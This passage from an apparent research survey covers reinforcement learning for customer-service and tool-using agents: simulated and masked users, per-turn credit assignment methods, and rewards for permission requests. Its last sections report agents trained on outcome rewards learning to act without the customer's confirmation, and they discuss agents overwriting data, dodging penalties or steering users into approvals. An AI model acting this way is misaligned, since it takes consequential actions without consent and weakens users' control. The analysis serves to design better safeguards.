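| *MUA-RL*, 32B, telecom | 24.8 | 19.3 | 28.3 |
| 2026 baseline, 14B, retail | 49.1 | 47.4 | 69.0 |
| 2026 baseline, 14B, airline | 26.0 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| 2026 baseline, 14B, telecom | 2.6 | 1.8 | 26.3 |

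Reinforcement learning with a simulated customer clearly improved retail service. But *MUA-RL* trained its agent on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the same numbers as in the benchmark's test set, and τ²-bench covers the same two domains. The agent's retail and airline scores may therefore overstate how well it would handle new requests.

Neither group trained on telecom tasks, so telecom is a better test of general skill. The *MUA-RL* model gained only 3.5 points over the original on these tasks. The 2026 baseline gained far more, but the two papers report very different telecom scores for the same original model, Qwen3 14B (29.9% and 2.6%). Much of the baseline's gain may therefore come from learning to cope with a particular test setup.

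These results also don't show whether the agents learned to ask better questions. In *MUA-RL*, conversations grew longer early in training and then settled at 21 to 23 turns, and the agent transferred fewer customers to a human. Both changes could have happened because the agent used the database better.

Simulated customers also make the job easier than real ones do. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, found that the same GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real people as customers, and 82.4% to 84.4% with three frontier models playing the customers. This fits the finding in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that simulated users volunteer more information at the start. Simulated customers make mistakes too. Barres and colleagues put the simulated retail customer's error rate at 40%, with critical errors at 12%.

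### Hiding parts of the customer's replies

If real customers say less than simulated ones, an obvious remedy is to train the agent with customers who say less. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) tested this in *Not Every User Says It All*. They kept the same simulated customer but hid part of what it said. A program splits each reply into sentences and, with probability p, replaces each sentence with the marker "inaudible". The opening message always arrives complete.

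In the paper's example, a customer wants to return a water bottle, gives the order number, and asks for a refund to the original credit card. The agent receives this message with a marker in place of the sentence that gives the order number. It can ask for the number or, in some domains, find it through the customer's account. The simulated customer doesn't know that anything is missing.

Masking changes only what reaches the agent, and the researchers can check exactly what the agent missed. Telling the simulator to be vague instead might also have changed what the customer knew or wanted. The researchers had tried using a smaller model as a weaker customer, but which simulator produced the better agent changed as training went on.

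They tried fixed values of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for p, a mixture of all three, and a schedule that raised p gradually from 0 to 0.4. When p is 0.4, a two-sentence answer arrives complete 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The agents were Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 2 billion parameters. An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, simulated the customer. GRPO training used 80 retail tasks from τ²-bench or 120 ToolWOZ tasks.

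The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates in percent. A clear customer is one with p = 0.

| Customer in training | τ²-bench: clear | τ²-bench: p = 0.2 | τ²-bench: p = 0.4 | ToolWOZ: clear | ToolWOZ: p = 0.2 | ToolWOZ: p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| Clear | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| p = 0.2 | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
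| p = 0.4 | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| Mixture | 51.0 | 44.1 | 43.1 | 86.1 | 82.7 | 77.8 |
| Rising p | 52.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 | 86.5 | 80.1 | 75.4 |

Every agent in the table did worse with masked customers than with clear ones. On τ²-bench, the agent trained with clear customers scored 53.9% with clear customers and 41.2% with masked ones. Training with clear customers still improved results with masked ones, where the untrained model scored 32.0%.

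Training with masked customers produced no reliable further gain. At p = 0.4, the best alternative beat the agent trained with clear customers by 1.9 points on τ²-bench and 3.2 points on ToolWOZ. Three training runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points, so chance could explain both differences.

On τ²-bench, the agents trained at a fixed p score lower than the clear-trained agent with clear customers and no higher with masked ones. Masking lowers their scores by only 5 to 8 points, but because they start lower, this small drop doesn't show that they are more robust. Bao and colleagues also compared these agents with the clear-trained one at four stages of training, with all three kinds of customer. The agents trained with masking were behind in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 7.2 points on average.

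The strongest evidence for masked training came from the 2-billion-parameter model. When tested on ToolWOZ at p = 0.2, the version trained at that setting completed 74.8% of tasks, compared with 69.2% for the version trained with clear customers. That difference is larger than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks but smaller than the spread between training runs.

Masked training did change how the agent talked to customers. When the researchers removed the mask, customers used an average of 28.7 sentences per conversation with the agent trained at p = 0.4, compared with 19.1 with the clear-trained agent, without taking more turns. The agent had apparently learned to get customers to repeat themselves. Repetition protects against a bad line, but it takes more effort from the customer, which the reward didn't penalize.

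### Asking at every gap

On ToolWOZ, Bao and colleagues added a prompt warning that the customer's reply might be incomplete and telling the agent to ask for a repeat before using a tool. The agent asked five times as often after a masked reply, but its success rate did not clearly improve. At p = 0.4, the rate changed by +1.9 points without training and −1.2 points after training with clear customers, both within the noise. By comparison, reinforcement learning had added 16.8 points.

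To find out what would have helped, the researchers returned to 150 points in ToolWOZ conversations where the mask seemed to have removed a detail the task needed. They continued the conversation from each point in different ways, four times each. The table shows how much each change raised the average reward, compared with continuing from the masked reply.

| Change at the fork | Gain in points | Share of the loss recovered |
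|---|---|---|
| The agent receives the original reply | 11.0 | 100% |
| The agent asks once for a repeat | 4.5 | 41% |
| The agent learns which booking fields are missing | 1.5 | 14% |
| The agent asks whenever the mask hides something | 1.3 | 12% |

Asking at every gap may do so little because complete replies are rare. At p = 0.4, a three-sentence reply arrives complete only 22% of the time. An agent that kept asking until it received one would need 4.6 replies on average, and many of the hidden sentences wouldn't matter to the booking. In the paper's main ToolWOZ experiments, a conversation ended after 16 agent turns, so an agent that used several on repeated requests would have few left for the booking. If the mask also applies to repeated answers, even a single request for a missing detail would fail 40% of the time.

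The researchers later found an error in how they had chosen the 150 points. In 39 of them, the mask hadn't hidden any required booking detail, and six more had partly wrong labels. One request recovered 3.0 of 11.8 points (25%) in the 105 correct cases and 7.2 of 7.7 points (94%) in the 39 cases with no required detail missing. In those 39 cases, the mask may have hidden preferences that affected the search, such as a price range.

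The audit therefore weakens the idea that a request helps most when it targets an essential booking detail. The advantage of one request over constant requests is uncertain, because the 3.2-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. The evidence that asking more often doesn't recover much of the loss is firmer, because both the prompt and the forks support it.

On τ²-bench, the agent already asked for most of the identifiers that the mask hid. Bao and colleagues traced order numbers, email addresses, names and similar details through 5,210 conversations from training at p = 0.4. When the mask hid one, the agent asked for it in 76% of cases, and 94% of these details were recovered, usually because the customer repeated them. Recovering a detail took 1.4 extra turns and had no measurable effect on the reward. Conversations in which the agent never recovered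 a hidden detail lost 28.9 points, but they made up only 2.8% of the total, so they account for 0.028 × 28.9 = 0.8 points of the 12.7-point loss.

The rest must come from other lost information, such as preferences or product details. Losing confirmations also changed the agent's behavior, since the agent trained with clear customers usually went ahead when the mask hid the customer's confirmation.

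Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't know which requirement is still open. When they asked the 4-billion-parameter agents which booking details the customer hadn't yet given, the agents listed 62–65% of the missing details but also 53–58% of those already given. The much larger gpt-oss-120b listed 75% of the missing details and only 2% of those already given. The faulty labels also affect these figures. Poor recognition can't be the whole problem, because telling the agent which fields were missing recovered only 14% of the loss. The agent also has to use that knowledge to choose a useful next step.

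### A bonus for repairs

Bao and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for repairing gaps. They took a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with clear customers and trained it for another 40 steps on ToolWOZ with a bonus of 0.1. One version got the bonus for any repair, such as asking for missing information. Another got it only if the repair recovered something the mask had hidden. A third version trained on the same tasks without a bonus.

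Neither bonus made the agent attempt more repairs or complete more tasks. On 100 new tasks, the differences from the agent without a bonus ranged from −1.4 to +1.8 points, all within the margin of error.

This is largely because GRPO compares only rollouts of the same task, so the bonus can teach the agent something only when some rollouts in a group receive it and others don't. The bonus added a signal different from the task reward in 6.6% of groups when any repair counted, and in 1.9% when the repair had to recover a hidden detail. The broader bonus also rewarded behavior it wasn't meant to, with 36% of the bonuses going to routine questions after the customer's opening message.

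In the HiL-Bench experiment, by contrast, rewarding useful questions did change how a model asked. The reward there depended only on the questions, not on whether the model completed the task. In Bao and colleagues' test, the bonus was a tenth of the reward for completing the task. They didn't try a larger bonus or longer training, so their result doesn't rule out repair bonuses in general. They switched instead to STAGPO, which gives credit to individual turns and did better with masked customers on ToolWOZ.

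### Noise, markers and more realistic customers

The τ²-bench scores for trained agents come from 34 tasks, most of them with three attempts each, so a single conversation changes a score by about one point. One 2-billion-parameter agent scored 46.1% in its first evaluation and 37.3% in each of the next two. The researchers also trained many of the agents only once. The experiment therefore rules out a large, consistent benefit from masked training, but it could easily have missed a benefit of two or three points. Larger models may gain more, since the test with gpt-oss-120b suggests they are better at recognizing what is missing.

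The masking is also artificial. The marker shows the agent exactly where something is missing, while nothing shows it that a real customer has forgotten to mention a preference, so the real problem is harder in that way. It is also easier in one way, because people usually leave things out for a reason, and an agent could learn which details customers tend to forget, whereas random deletion has no such pattern to learn.

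The *MIMESIS* results suggest that this difference matters. Phan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human conversations to play the user, including behaviors such as leaving preferences unstated, changing requirements and not cooperating with requests for clarification. They then trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. Across eight environments, the first agent did better with each of nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with. Training with a more difficult simulated user can therefore produce a better agent, at least when the difficult behavior resembles that of real people. But the nine test users were also language models, so the comparison doesn't show which agent would serve human customers better.

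## Giving credit to one question in a long run

A question at step 5 of a run can decide the result at step 40, but GRPO gives both steps the same credit. Training can still pick out a useful question, but only by comparing many rollouts. Suppose a question raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. Rollouts with the question then have an average advantage about 0.2 higher than rollouts without it, while the advantage of any single rollout is around +1 or −1. It takes about 200 rollouts of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

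Credit often goes to the wrong steps in training search agents, which look up evidence before they answer. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) examined the searches that led up to the first result containing the answer. Between 38% and 51% of the tokens in those searches belonged to rollouts that later answered wrongly, so GRPO penalized them. Between 33% and 40% of the tokens that earned positive credit belonged to redundant searches or to rollouts whose answers had no basis in the evidence.

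Several methods give each step its own credit. They differ mainly in what they compare the step with.

### A critic that has the solution

An early method used a critic, a second model that scores each of the agent's messages. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ColBench, the paper's own benchmark of collaborative tasks. In the programming half, the agent writes a short Python function from a vague description, after up to ten exchanges with a simulated colleague who has the reference code. The reward is 1 if the function passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The critic is used only in training, so it can see the reference code, which the agent never sees.

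The critic is a language model, and its score for a message a is

A(h, a) = (1/L) Σ log [π_critic(aₗ | h, c) / π_start(aₗ | h, c)]

Here h is the conversation so far, c is the reference code, aₗ is one of the message's L tokens, and π_start is the critic before training. The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same function, one more successful than the other. Training raises the total score of the messages in the better conversation relative to the total in the worse one. Over many pairs, the critic must learn which messages made the difference, using the reference code to identify which details mattered.

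The agent then proposes 16 alternative messages at each turn, the critic ranks them, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the agent to prefer the top half to the bottom half.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 22.4% of 1,000 new programming tasks before training and 40.4% after. DPO on whole conversations, with no critic, reached 34.4%. When the critic didn't have the reference code, the agent solved only 31.2%, less than with no critic. With 3,000 recorded conversations, the method did worse than DPO, and it overtook DPO only with more.

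### Rewards for single turns

Some tasks can reward individual turns without a critic. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight training environments, called gyms, in which a turn earns a reward if it makes measurable progress, such as drawing out a traveler's preference. They calculate the advantage of turn t as

Aₜ = (r̃ₜ − μ) / σ

where r̃ₜ is the credit for the turn, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rollout scores in the group. They tried several ways of setting both the turn credit and the rollout score. The table shows average scores over the eight gyms for Qwen3 models of two sizes.

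| Credit for a turn | Score for the rollout | 8B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every turn | Discounted sum of rewards | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Discounted sum of later rewards | Discounted sum of rewards | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| The turn's own reward, rescaled | Discounted sum of rewards | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| Same for every turn | Plain sum of rewards | 0.508 | 0.466 |

(The paper calls the credit in the first and last rows a constant. It presumably means the rollout's own score, as in GRPO, because a constant shared by all rollouts would give them all the same advantage.)

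Giving every turn the same credit worked best. Using each turn's raw reward made training collapse, because most turns earn nothing. In a guessing game like twenty questions, a question that rules out half the possibilities earns no reward, though the final guess depends on it. Rescaling the raw rewards gives every turn that earns nothing a credit of 0.5, whether the question was clever or pointless. Crediting a turn with discounted later rewards gives more credit to turns just before a reward, so a decisive question asked early gets less than a routine step near the end.

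Discounting the rollout score helped more than distinguishing between turns. The discounted score is Σ γʲ⁻¹rⱼ, where rⱼ is the reward at turn j and γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.66 at turn 5 and 0.39 at turn 10. An unnecessary question delays every later reward, so the discount penalizes interrupting the user, although it penalizes a tool call just as much.

### Credit for changing the next action

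Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward a question by how much the answer changes what the agent does next. After a rollout ends, a program takes the action that followed the answer and calculates its probability twice. The first calculation uses the real history, and the second replaces the answer with "No information found." The reward for turn t is the average difference:

rₜ = (1/L) Σ [log π(yₖ | history, answer) − log π(yₖ | history, placeholder)]

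where yₖ is one of the L tokens in the next action. Suppose the agent in the invoice example asks about the time zone and then edits the code. If each token of the edit has a probability of 0.9 with the answer and 0.6 without it, the question earns log 0.9 − log 0.6 = 0.41. If the agent would have made the same edit anyway, the question earns about 0.

The program normalizes these rewards across the group and adds them to the GRPO advantage:

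A = A_outcome + β g A_info, with g = 1 / (1 + exp(σ/T))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in the group, and β and T are fixed settings. The weight g is 0.5 when every rollout has the same outcome and approaches 0 as the outcomes diverge. The agent can therefore learn from groups in which every rollout fails, which provide no learning signal under plain GRPO. Early in training, all rollouts had the same outcome in 31–42% of groups in the UserRL gyms and ColBench, and in 76–81% of groups on τ²-bench.

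InfoPO needs no extra conversations, but its additional calculations made training take about 1.63 times as long. Across 13 scores from the three benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.326 before training, 0.416 after training with UserRL and 0.481 after training with InfoPO. When trained with the information reward alone, it averaged 0.319, slightly below its score before training. An answer can change the agent's next action without improving it, so training still needs the outcome reward.

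The agent may learn to ask broad questions that produce long, distracting answers. Kong and colleagues found that 59% of the turns with the highest information rewards were questions about a specific detail of the task, while 12% were generic questions. When they held the weight g constant, generic questions became much more common.

A more basic limitation in a long run is that the reward depends only on how the answer affects the next action. If the agent asks about the time zone at step 5 and first uses the answer at step 12, the answer may barely affect step 6, so the question would get almost no information credit.

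Other researchers have looked for a signal outside the agent's own probabilities. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures information gain with a frozen model to reduce the risk of training collapse. Zhao and colleagues' method, for which they trained their 14-billion-parameter customer-service baseline, uses the simulated user's next reaction as credit for the agent's preceding message.

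### The same conversation with and without the question

An agent may ask a good question, use the answer and succeed, although it would have succeeded without asking. *CLEAT* tests for this during training by continuing the same conversation in both ways. At a chosen point, a program draws up a list of up to six details that may be missing. It then runs five continuations with the same simulated user and the same hidden goal. In two of them the agent simply proceeds, in two it first asks about a promising detail, and in one it first asks about a different detail. The estimated value of asking about detail z is

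value(z) = average result after asking about z − average result after proceeding

An agent that proceeds can still ask questions on its own, so the estimate measures only what this question adds.

Suppose both continuations that begin with the time-zone question succeed, but only one of the two without it does. The question's estimated value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and each continuation that begins with it gets an advantage of +0.5. The two continuations without it serve as each other's baseline, so the successful one gets +1 and the failed one −1. Because CLEAT doesn't divide by a standard deviation, a question that helps a lot gets more credit than one that helps a little. But every later step in a continuation still gets that continuation's advantage.

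A single estimate is very noisy. If the agent succeeds half the time either way, comparing two continuations with two others gives a standard error of 0.5. CLEAT therefore trains a small network, the controller, on many such estimates to predict a question's value. During training, the controller helps choose which questions to test. Afterwards, it makes the agent ask the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

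The table compares three methods on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Scores are percentages, averaged over three runs. AskMind consists of problems from which the researchers removed a necessary fact.

| Method | Travel planning | AskMind | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench retail | τ²-bench telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.3 | 39.7 | 24.3 | 27.5 | 24.2 |
| InfoPO | 35.4 | 46.3 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 22.5 |
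| CLEAT | 63.7 | 48.4 | 35.0 | 32.5 | 24.9 |

The gain on travel planning is far larger than the variation between runs, but the gain on telecom is well within it. The list of candidate details explains little of the travel result, since GRPO with the same list reached only 44.8%. Adding the paired comparisons and the controller raised this to 56.2% in a version where the controller did not help choose which questions to test. The trained agent reached 59.5% without the controller, so it had learned to ask useful questions itself.

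InfoPO's travel score shows how much such comparisons depend on the setup. In both papers, the untrained model scored about 27% on travel planning. InfoPO raised this to 58.9% in Kong and colleagues' experiments, but only to 35.4% in the CLEAT experiments, which used a different simulated user and training settings.

CLEAT needs to continue a conversation several times from the same point, which is possible only with a simulated user. It also applies a penalty for interrupting the user only where the benchmark sets one. Otherwise the controller's threshold is zero, so the agent asks whenever the expected gain is positive.

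### Comparing turns in the same situation

Ordinary GRPO groups already contain some of the comparisons that CLEAT creates, because several rollouts of one task often pass through the same situation. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) used this to give credit to individual steps without extra rollouts. In a simulated online shop, for example, the method finds rollouts that reached the same page and compares what the agent did there. But two conversations almost never contain the same words, so exact matching rarely works when the agent talks to a user.

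Bao and colleagues get around this in STAGPO (state-grouped policy optimization), the method they turned to after their repair bonuses failed. It works in five steps:

1. Before each action, the agent writes a structured note that the customer can't see. The note records what the task needs, what information is missing, and the last three tool calls with their outcomes.
2. A program reduces the note to a short key. For ToolWOZ, the key contains the current domain, the pending action, which booking details the agent knows, and what kind of result the last tool call returned. It leaves out the values, so two rollouts that know different dates can have the same key.
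3. The program groups turns from the same task that have the same key, provided they come from at least three of the eight rollouts.
4. It gives each turn a discounted return, G = γᵀ⁻ᵗR, where R is the rollout's reward, T is its last turn, t is the current turn and γ is 0.95.
5. It compares this return with the average return Ḡ of the group and adds the result to the GRPO advantage:

A_step = (G − Ḡ) / σ

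A = A_GRPO + A_step

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for the whole task, and the program limits A_step to between −3 and 3. Turns outside any group keep their ordinary GRPO advantage.

In the paper's example, three rollouts reach a point where the agent has found restaurants and knows the area, the type of food and the number of people, but not the day. In two of them, the agent asks for the day and later books a table. In the third, it tries to book without the day, fails and runs out of turns. Four of the task's eight rollouts succeed, so σ is 0.5 and the GRPO advantages are +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures.

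| What the agent does | Turns left | Return | Step credit | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day and succeeds | 3 | 0.857 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| Asks for the day and succeeds | 5 | 0.774 | +0.46 | +1.46 |
| Books without the day and fails | 11 | 0 | −1.09 | −2.09 |

The average return is 0.544. Both questions get more credit than the ungrouped turns in their rollouts, and booking without the day gets a larger penalty. The faster of the two successful rollouts also gets slightly more credit.

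The note doesn't have to be accurate, because the program can still group the right turns if the agent makes the same mistake in every rollout. Bao and colleagues had earlier tried rewarding the agent for accurate notes, but accuracy barely correlated with success within a group, and the extra reward lowered task performance in training.

The step credit still comes from the rollout's own outcome, which *PGPO* (2026) identifies as a limitation of this kind of grouping. If the agent asks for the day and then fails for another reason, its return is 0, the same as if it had never asked. When every rollout fails, all returns are 0 and the grouping adds nothing.

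The discount also weakens the credit for early questions. If the two successful rollouts in the example had each needed another 35 turns after the question, their returns would have been 0.17 and their step credit only +0.11. This weakening is minor within ToolWOZ's 16-turn limit, but it would matter in a long coding task.

### What grouping adds with masked customers

Bao and colleagues tested STAGPO mainly with their masked customers, whose replies reach the agent with some sentences missing. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 33 of its own successful conversations. The table shows the success rates on ToolWOZ of a 2-billion-parameter model trained and tested with 40% of sentences masked.

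| Method | From the original model | After imitation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| GRPO with written notes | not reported | 60.1% |
| UserRL | not reported | 57.9% |
| InfoPO | 74.0% | not reported |
| STAGPO | 67.1% | 76.8% |

The agent in the second row is the most informative control. It wrote the same notes as the STAGPO agent and started from the same imitation stage, but the program didn't group its turns. It scored 16.7 points lower than STAGPO and no better than GRPO without notes, so the benefit came from the grouping.

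STAGPO's lead is smaller against GRPO at its best. Imitation made GRPO worse and STAGPO better, so the fairest comparison is between GRPO without imitation, at 72.0%, and STAGPO with it, at 76.8%. The three GRPO runs scored between 69.1% and 75.2%, and the three STAGPO runs between 75.7% and 77.4%. STAGPO leads InfoPO by only 2.8 points, on 70 test tasks and a single InfoPO run, and nobody has reported how InfoPO does after the same imitation stage. When both training and testing used clear customers, InfoPO scored higher than STAGPO, at 85.3% to 82.3%.

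STAGPO depends on imitation because different rollouts have to produce matching keys. After imitation, the share of turns that belonged to a group rose from 30% to 48% during training. Without imitation, it fell from 24% to 19%.

After the same imitation stage, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 81.5% with STAGPO and 77.2% with GRPO when customers were heavily masked. With lighter masking or none, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other. These are single runs, but they suggest that step-level credit matters most when the agent often has to recover missing information.

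The STAGPO agent trained only with clear customers also did fairly well with masked ones. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 72.9% on heavily masked conversations, compared with 63.7% for GRPO trained with clear customers. GRPO trained with masked customers scored 72.0%, so in this case better credit assignment helped about as much as training with the more realistic masked customers.

The evidence from τ²-bench is much weaker. With masked customers, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% after an imitation stage followed by STAGPO and 39.6% after the same stage followed by GRPO, a difference of one conversation in 96. GRPO without that stage scored 24.0%. Two more STAGPO runs, trained with clear and lightly masked customers, scored 29.2% and 28.1% on the same test, about the same as the untrained model's 30.7%. The retail tasks also needed a different key, which the researchers designed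 by hand, and a reward that gave partial credit for failed conversations.

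## Why permission requests need their own reward

The methods for crediting a single question all measure how much the answer helps the agent do its task. Approval usually doesn't help with the task, so training that rewards only the result may teach the agent to stop asking for permission.

### Knowing and being allowed

Suppose a user tells an agent to remove the old draft from a folder that holds two drafts. The agent might ask "Which of the two files do you mean?" to get information it lacks. Even after it has identified the file and can delete it, it might ask "May I delete this file permanently?" to get the user's approval. It would not need to ask this if the user had requested a permanent deletion at the start. A single reply can also refuse permission and give the agent new information, such as "No, I still need the charts in it."

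*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent with separate actions for unclear instructions and critical screens. With clarify, the agent asks the user one question and resumes when the user answers. With call_user, it stops at a screen such as a payment or a deletion and hands control back to the user. The developers taught the agent when to use each action by having it imitate examples. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward computed from the device's final state. Such a reward can teach the agent to stop before a payment only if the correct final state is an unpaid order.

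The survey *Proactive Service Agents* gives a formal version of the difference. Tang and colleagues separate the agent's belief b about what the user wants from a ledger κ of what the user has authorized. The ledger lists the permitted objects, purposes and actions, and when each permission expires. It changes by the rule

κₜ₊₁ = K(κₜ, aₜ, fₜ)

where aₜ is the agent's action, K is the updating rule, and fₜ contains only feedback that the system has verified as consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal of consent. All other feedback can change only the belief. If a user has approved ten deletions in a row, the agent can reasonably believe that the user would approve an eleventh, but the ledger stays the same until the user does.

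Adding the ledger to the ask-or-act rule shows where the value of a permission request comes from. The agent now chooses the best action among those the ledger permits:

V(b, κ) = max Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), over the actions a that κ permits

Suppose the invoice agent has repaired the code and could also regenerate last year's invoices, which would overwrite the stored copies. Its work is worth 1 if it regenerates them and 0.4 if it leaves them alone, as it must without approval. If the user is 90% likely to agree, asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94, which is 0.54 more than leaving the old invoices alone. But if nothing limits the agent to permitted actions, it can get 1 by overwriting the invoices without asking, so asking lowers the expected value by 0.06.

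An outcome reward puts the agent in this second position because it counts the result of any action the tools allow. Tang and colleagues therefore argue that authorization must be a hard limit, since a large enough benefit can outweigh any ordinary penalty. Under this limit, when permission is unknown, the agent may ask but not act. They also rule out actions that are too likely to cause severe harm, even if the user has approved them. This part of the survey is theoretical and doesn't test an agent trained under such limits.

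### How an outcome reward removes the request

Suppose a program gives the invoice agent a reward of 1 if the stored invoices are correct at the end, and 80% of the rollouts that overwrite them succeed. The simulated user approves 98% of requests. When the user refuses, the agent obeys and the reward is 0. The extra exchange also makes one run in a hundred hit its length limit. The expected rewards are:

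- Overwrites without asking: 0.80
- Asks first: 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.776

Even if the user always agreed and length didn't matter, asking could only equal the other strategy.

The pressure against asking is weak at first. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the reward gap of 0.024 lowers the average advantage of rollouts with a request by 0.06. The gap would reach twice its standard error only after more than 2,000 rollouts with a request and as many without. If the reward also shrinks by 5% with each extra turn, as it does under some of the discounted schemes, the reward gap grows to 0.06 and about 300 rollouts of each kind are enough.

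Most rewards designed for information questions would not teach an agent to request permission. In PPP, the simulated user answers from the precise version of the task, which may not say whether the agent can overwrite something. A request for approval would then probably count as medium effort and incur a penalty of 0.1. The HiL-Bench judge would mark the request as irrelevant unless an annotator had planted a blocker about approval. CLEAT estimates a question's value by comparing runs with and without it, so it would assign the request a value of zero or less.

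InfoPO is a partial exception. It rewards a question when the answer makes the agent's next action more likely, and a "yes" has that effect if the agent would otherwise wait. But if the agent would go ahead anyway, the request earns almost no reward.

The training environment also lacks the harm that makes approval matter. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, says developers must train web agents on a copy of the site or with simulated back-ends, because an exploring agent might press a real delete button thousands of times. It recommends that people confirm risky actions only after the agent reaches the live system. This precaution is sensible, but it means the agent learns where deletions hurt nobody and need no approval. Training therefore doesn't reflect the harm unless the developers put it into the reward.

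### When the customer's "yes" is lost

Bao and colleagues found evidence of this problem in the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark in which an agent must get a customer's agreement before changing an order. In their experiments with masked customers, a marker sometimes replaced the sentence in which the customer said yes. The reward checked only the final database.

| 4-billion-parameter agent | Asks again | Proceeds |
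|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74% | 18% |
| After training with clear customers | not reported | 78% |

The agents had already asked for confirmation. The trained one asked again in at most 22% of cases and usually went ahead without an answer. Bao and colleagues conclude that training taught it to skip confirmation, but it had asked and then not waited for the answer. Every reply during its training had arrived complete, so it had probably learned that a tool call comes right after a request for confirmation.

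Going ahead was the better choice by the benchmark's standard. The customer had agreed, so the change was correct, and the agent saved a turn. But the agent acted without consent by the ledger's standard. The marker would also look the same if it hid a "no", so the trained agent would presumably have overridden some refusals too, although the experiment didn't measure this.

Bao and colleagues don't say how many lost confirmations the percentages are based on. The change from 18% to 78% is much larger than the differences of a few percentage points between their training methods, but it comes from one small model and one training setup, so it doesn't show how a larger model with safety training would behave.

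### Penalties for acting without approval

A simple remedy is to subtract a penalty P when the agent takes a consequential action without recorded approval. The size of P matters. Let s be the chance that the action leads to success and r the chance that the user refuses. If a refusal means the agent fails the task, then asking is worth (1 − r)s and acting without approval is worth s − P. Asking is better when

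P > r × s

With s = 0.8, a penalty of 0.1 is enough when users refuse 2% of requests but not when they refuse half of them. A small penalty can therefore teach an agent to ask when the user would almost certainly agree, and to go ahead without asking when the user would probably refuse. If the outcome reward is at most 1, a penalty above 1 removes the incentive to skip asking.

With GRPO, the penalty has no effect when every rollout in a group overwrites the invoices without asking, because it lowers all their rewards equally. Developers would therefore do better to introduce the penalty while the model still asks, before an outcome reward trains it to stop.

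A penalty P for acting without required approval can make the agent ask too often. If each request lowers the reward by c and the agent thinks there is a probability w that an action needs approval, asking raises the expected reward when w × P > c, ignoring the chance that the user refuses. With P = 1 and c = 0.05, the agent should ask whenever w is above 5%, which could mean asking before many harmless actions. Training on tasks in which the user has already approved the action would help, since another request there only lowers the reward. Developers also have to check that the agent isn't avoiding the penalty by leaving difficult parts of the job undone.

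Users may not want an agent to save every request for the end of a task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners respond to permission requests, cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm actions at points during the task.

### Simulated users who sometimes refuse

Developers can also have the simulated user refuse some requests and make the correct result depend on the answer. If the user would refuse, the correct final state leaves the old invoices untouched. Acting without asking now succeeds only when the user would have agreed, so its expected reward is (1 − r)s, where r is the probability that the user refuses. Asking has an expected reward of s − c, which is higher when r is greater than c/s. With c = 0.05 and s = 0.8, asking is better when the user would refuse more than about 6% of the time.

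This works by treating whether the user would agree as a missing fact, so it has the same weakness as other rewards for information questions. An agent that becomes good at predicting agreement learns to skip the request whenever it is confident. Tang and colleagues' ledger excludes treating likely willingness as actual consent. The reward therefore also needs a penalty for acting without asking, even when the user would have said yes. Refusals are still useful in training, because without them the agent never practices accepting one. According to the survey, a method can't learn when to hold back if its training environment contains no refusals or violations of authorization.

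Approvals from real people would not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise a simulated day in which an agent took actions beyond their original requests. In one condition, they first set a standing rule for each type of consequence. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes what appears to be the same study, with 113 participants, and reports that people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time. A reward based only on approval would therefore reinforce much of this overreach. It might also teach the agent to word its requests so that people agree.

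### Checking consent with a program or a grader

When a written policy specifies exactly what needs approval, a program can check whether the agent obtained it. In the retail tasks, the program could check for a message listing the details of the change, a "yes" from the customer, and a tool call with the same details, in that order. This check takes little compute and returns the same result each time.

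The program also has to track how far each approval extends. *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for AI agents' add-on skills, lets the user allow an action once, allow it for the session or deny it. Approval for a session keeps the limits of the original rule, so permission to write to one folder wouldn't extend to another. A training environment could keep the same record. The paper's evaluation allowed actions by default and didn't ask users for confirmation, so it doesn't show how people would use these choices.

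A program can enforce only the rules someone wrote, so it will miss a harmful action that isn't on its list. It may also accept "Shall I continue?" followed by "Sure" as permission, even if the agent never mentioned that continuing would erase last year's records.

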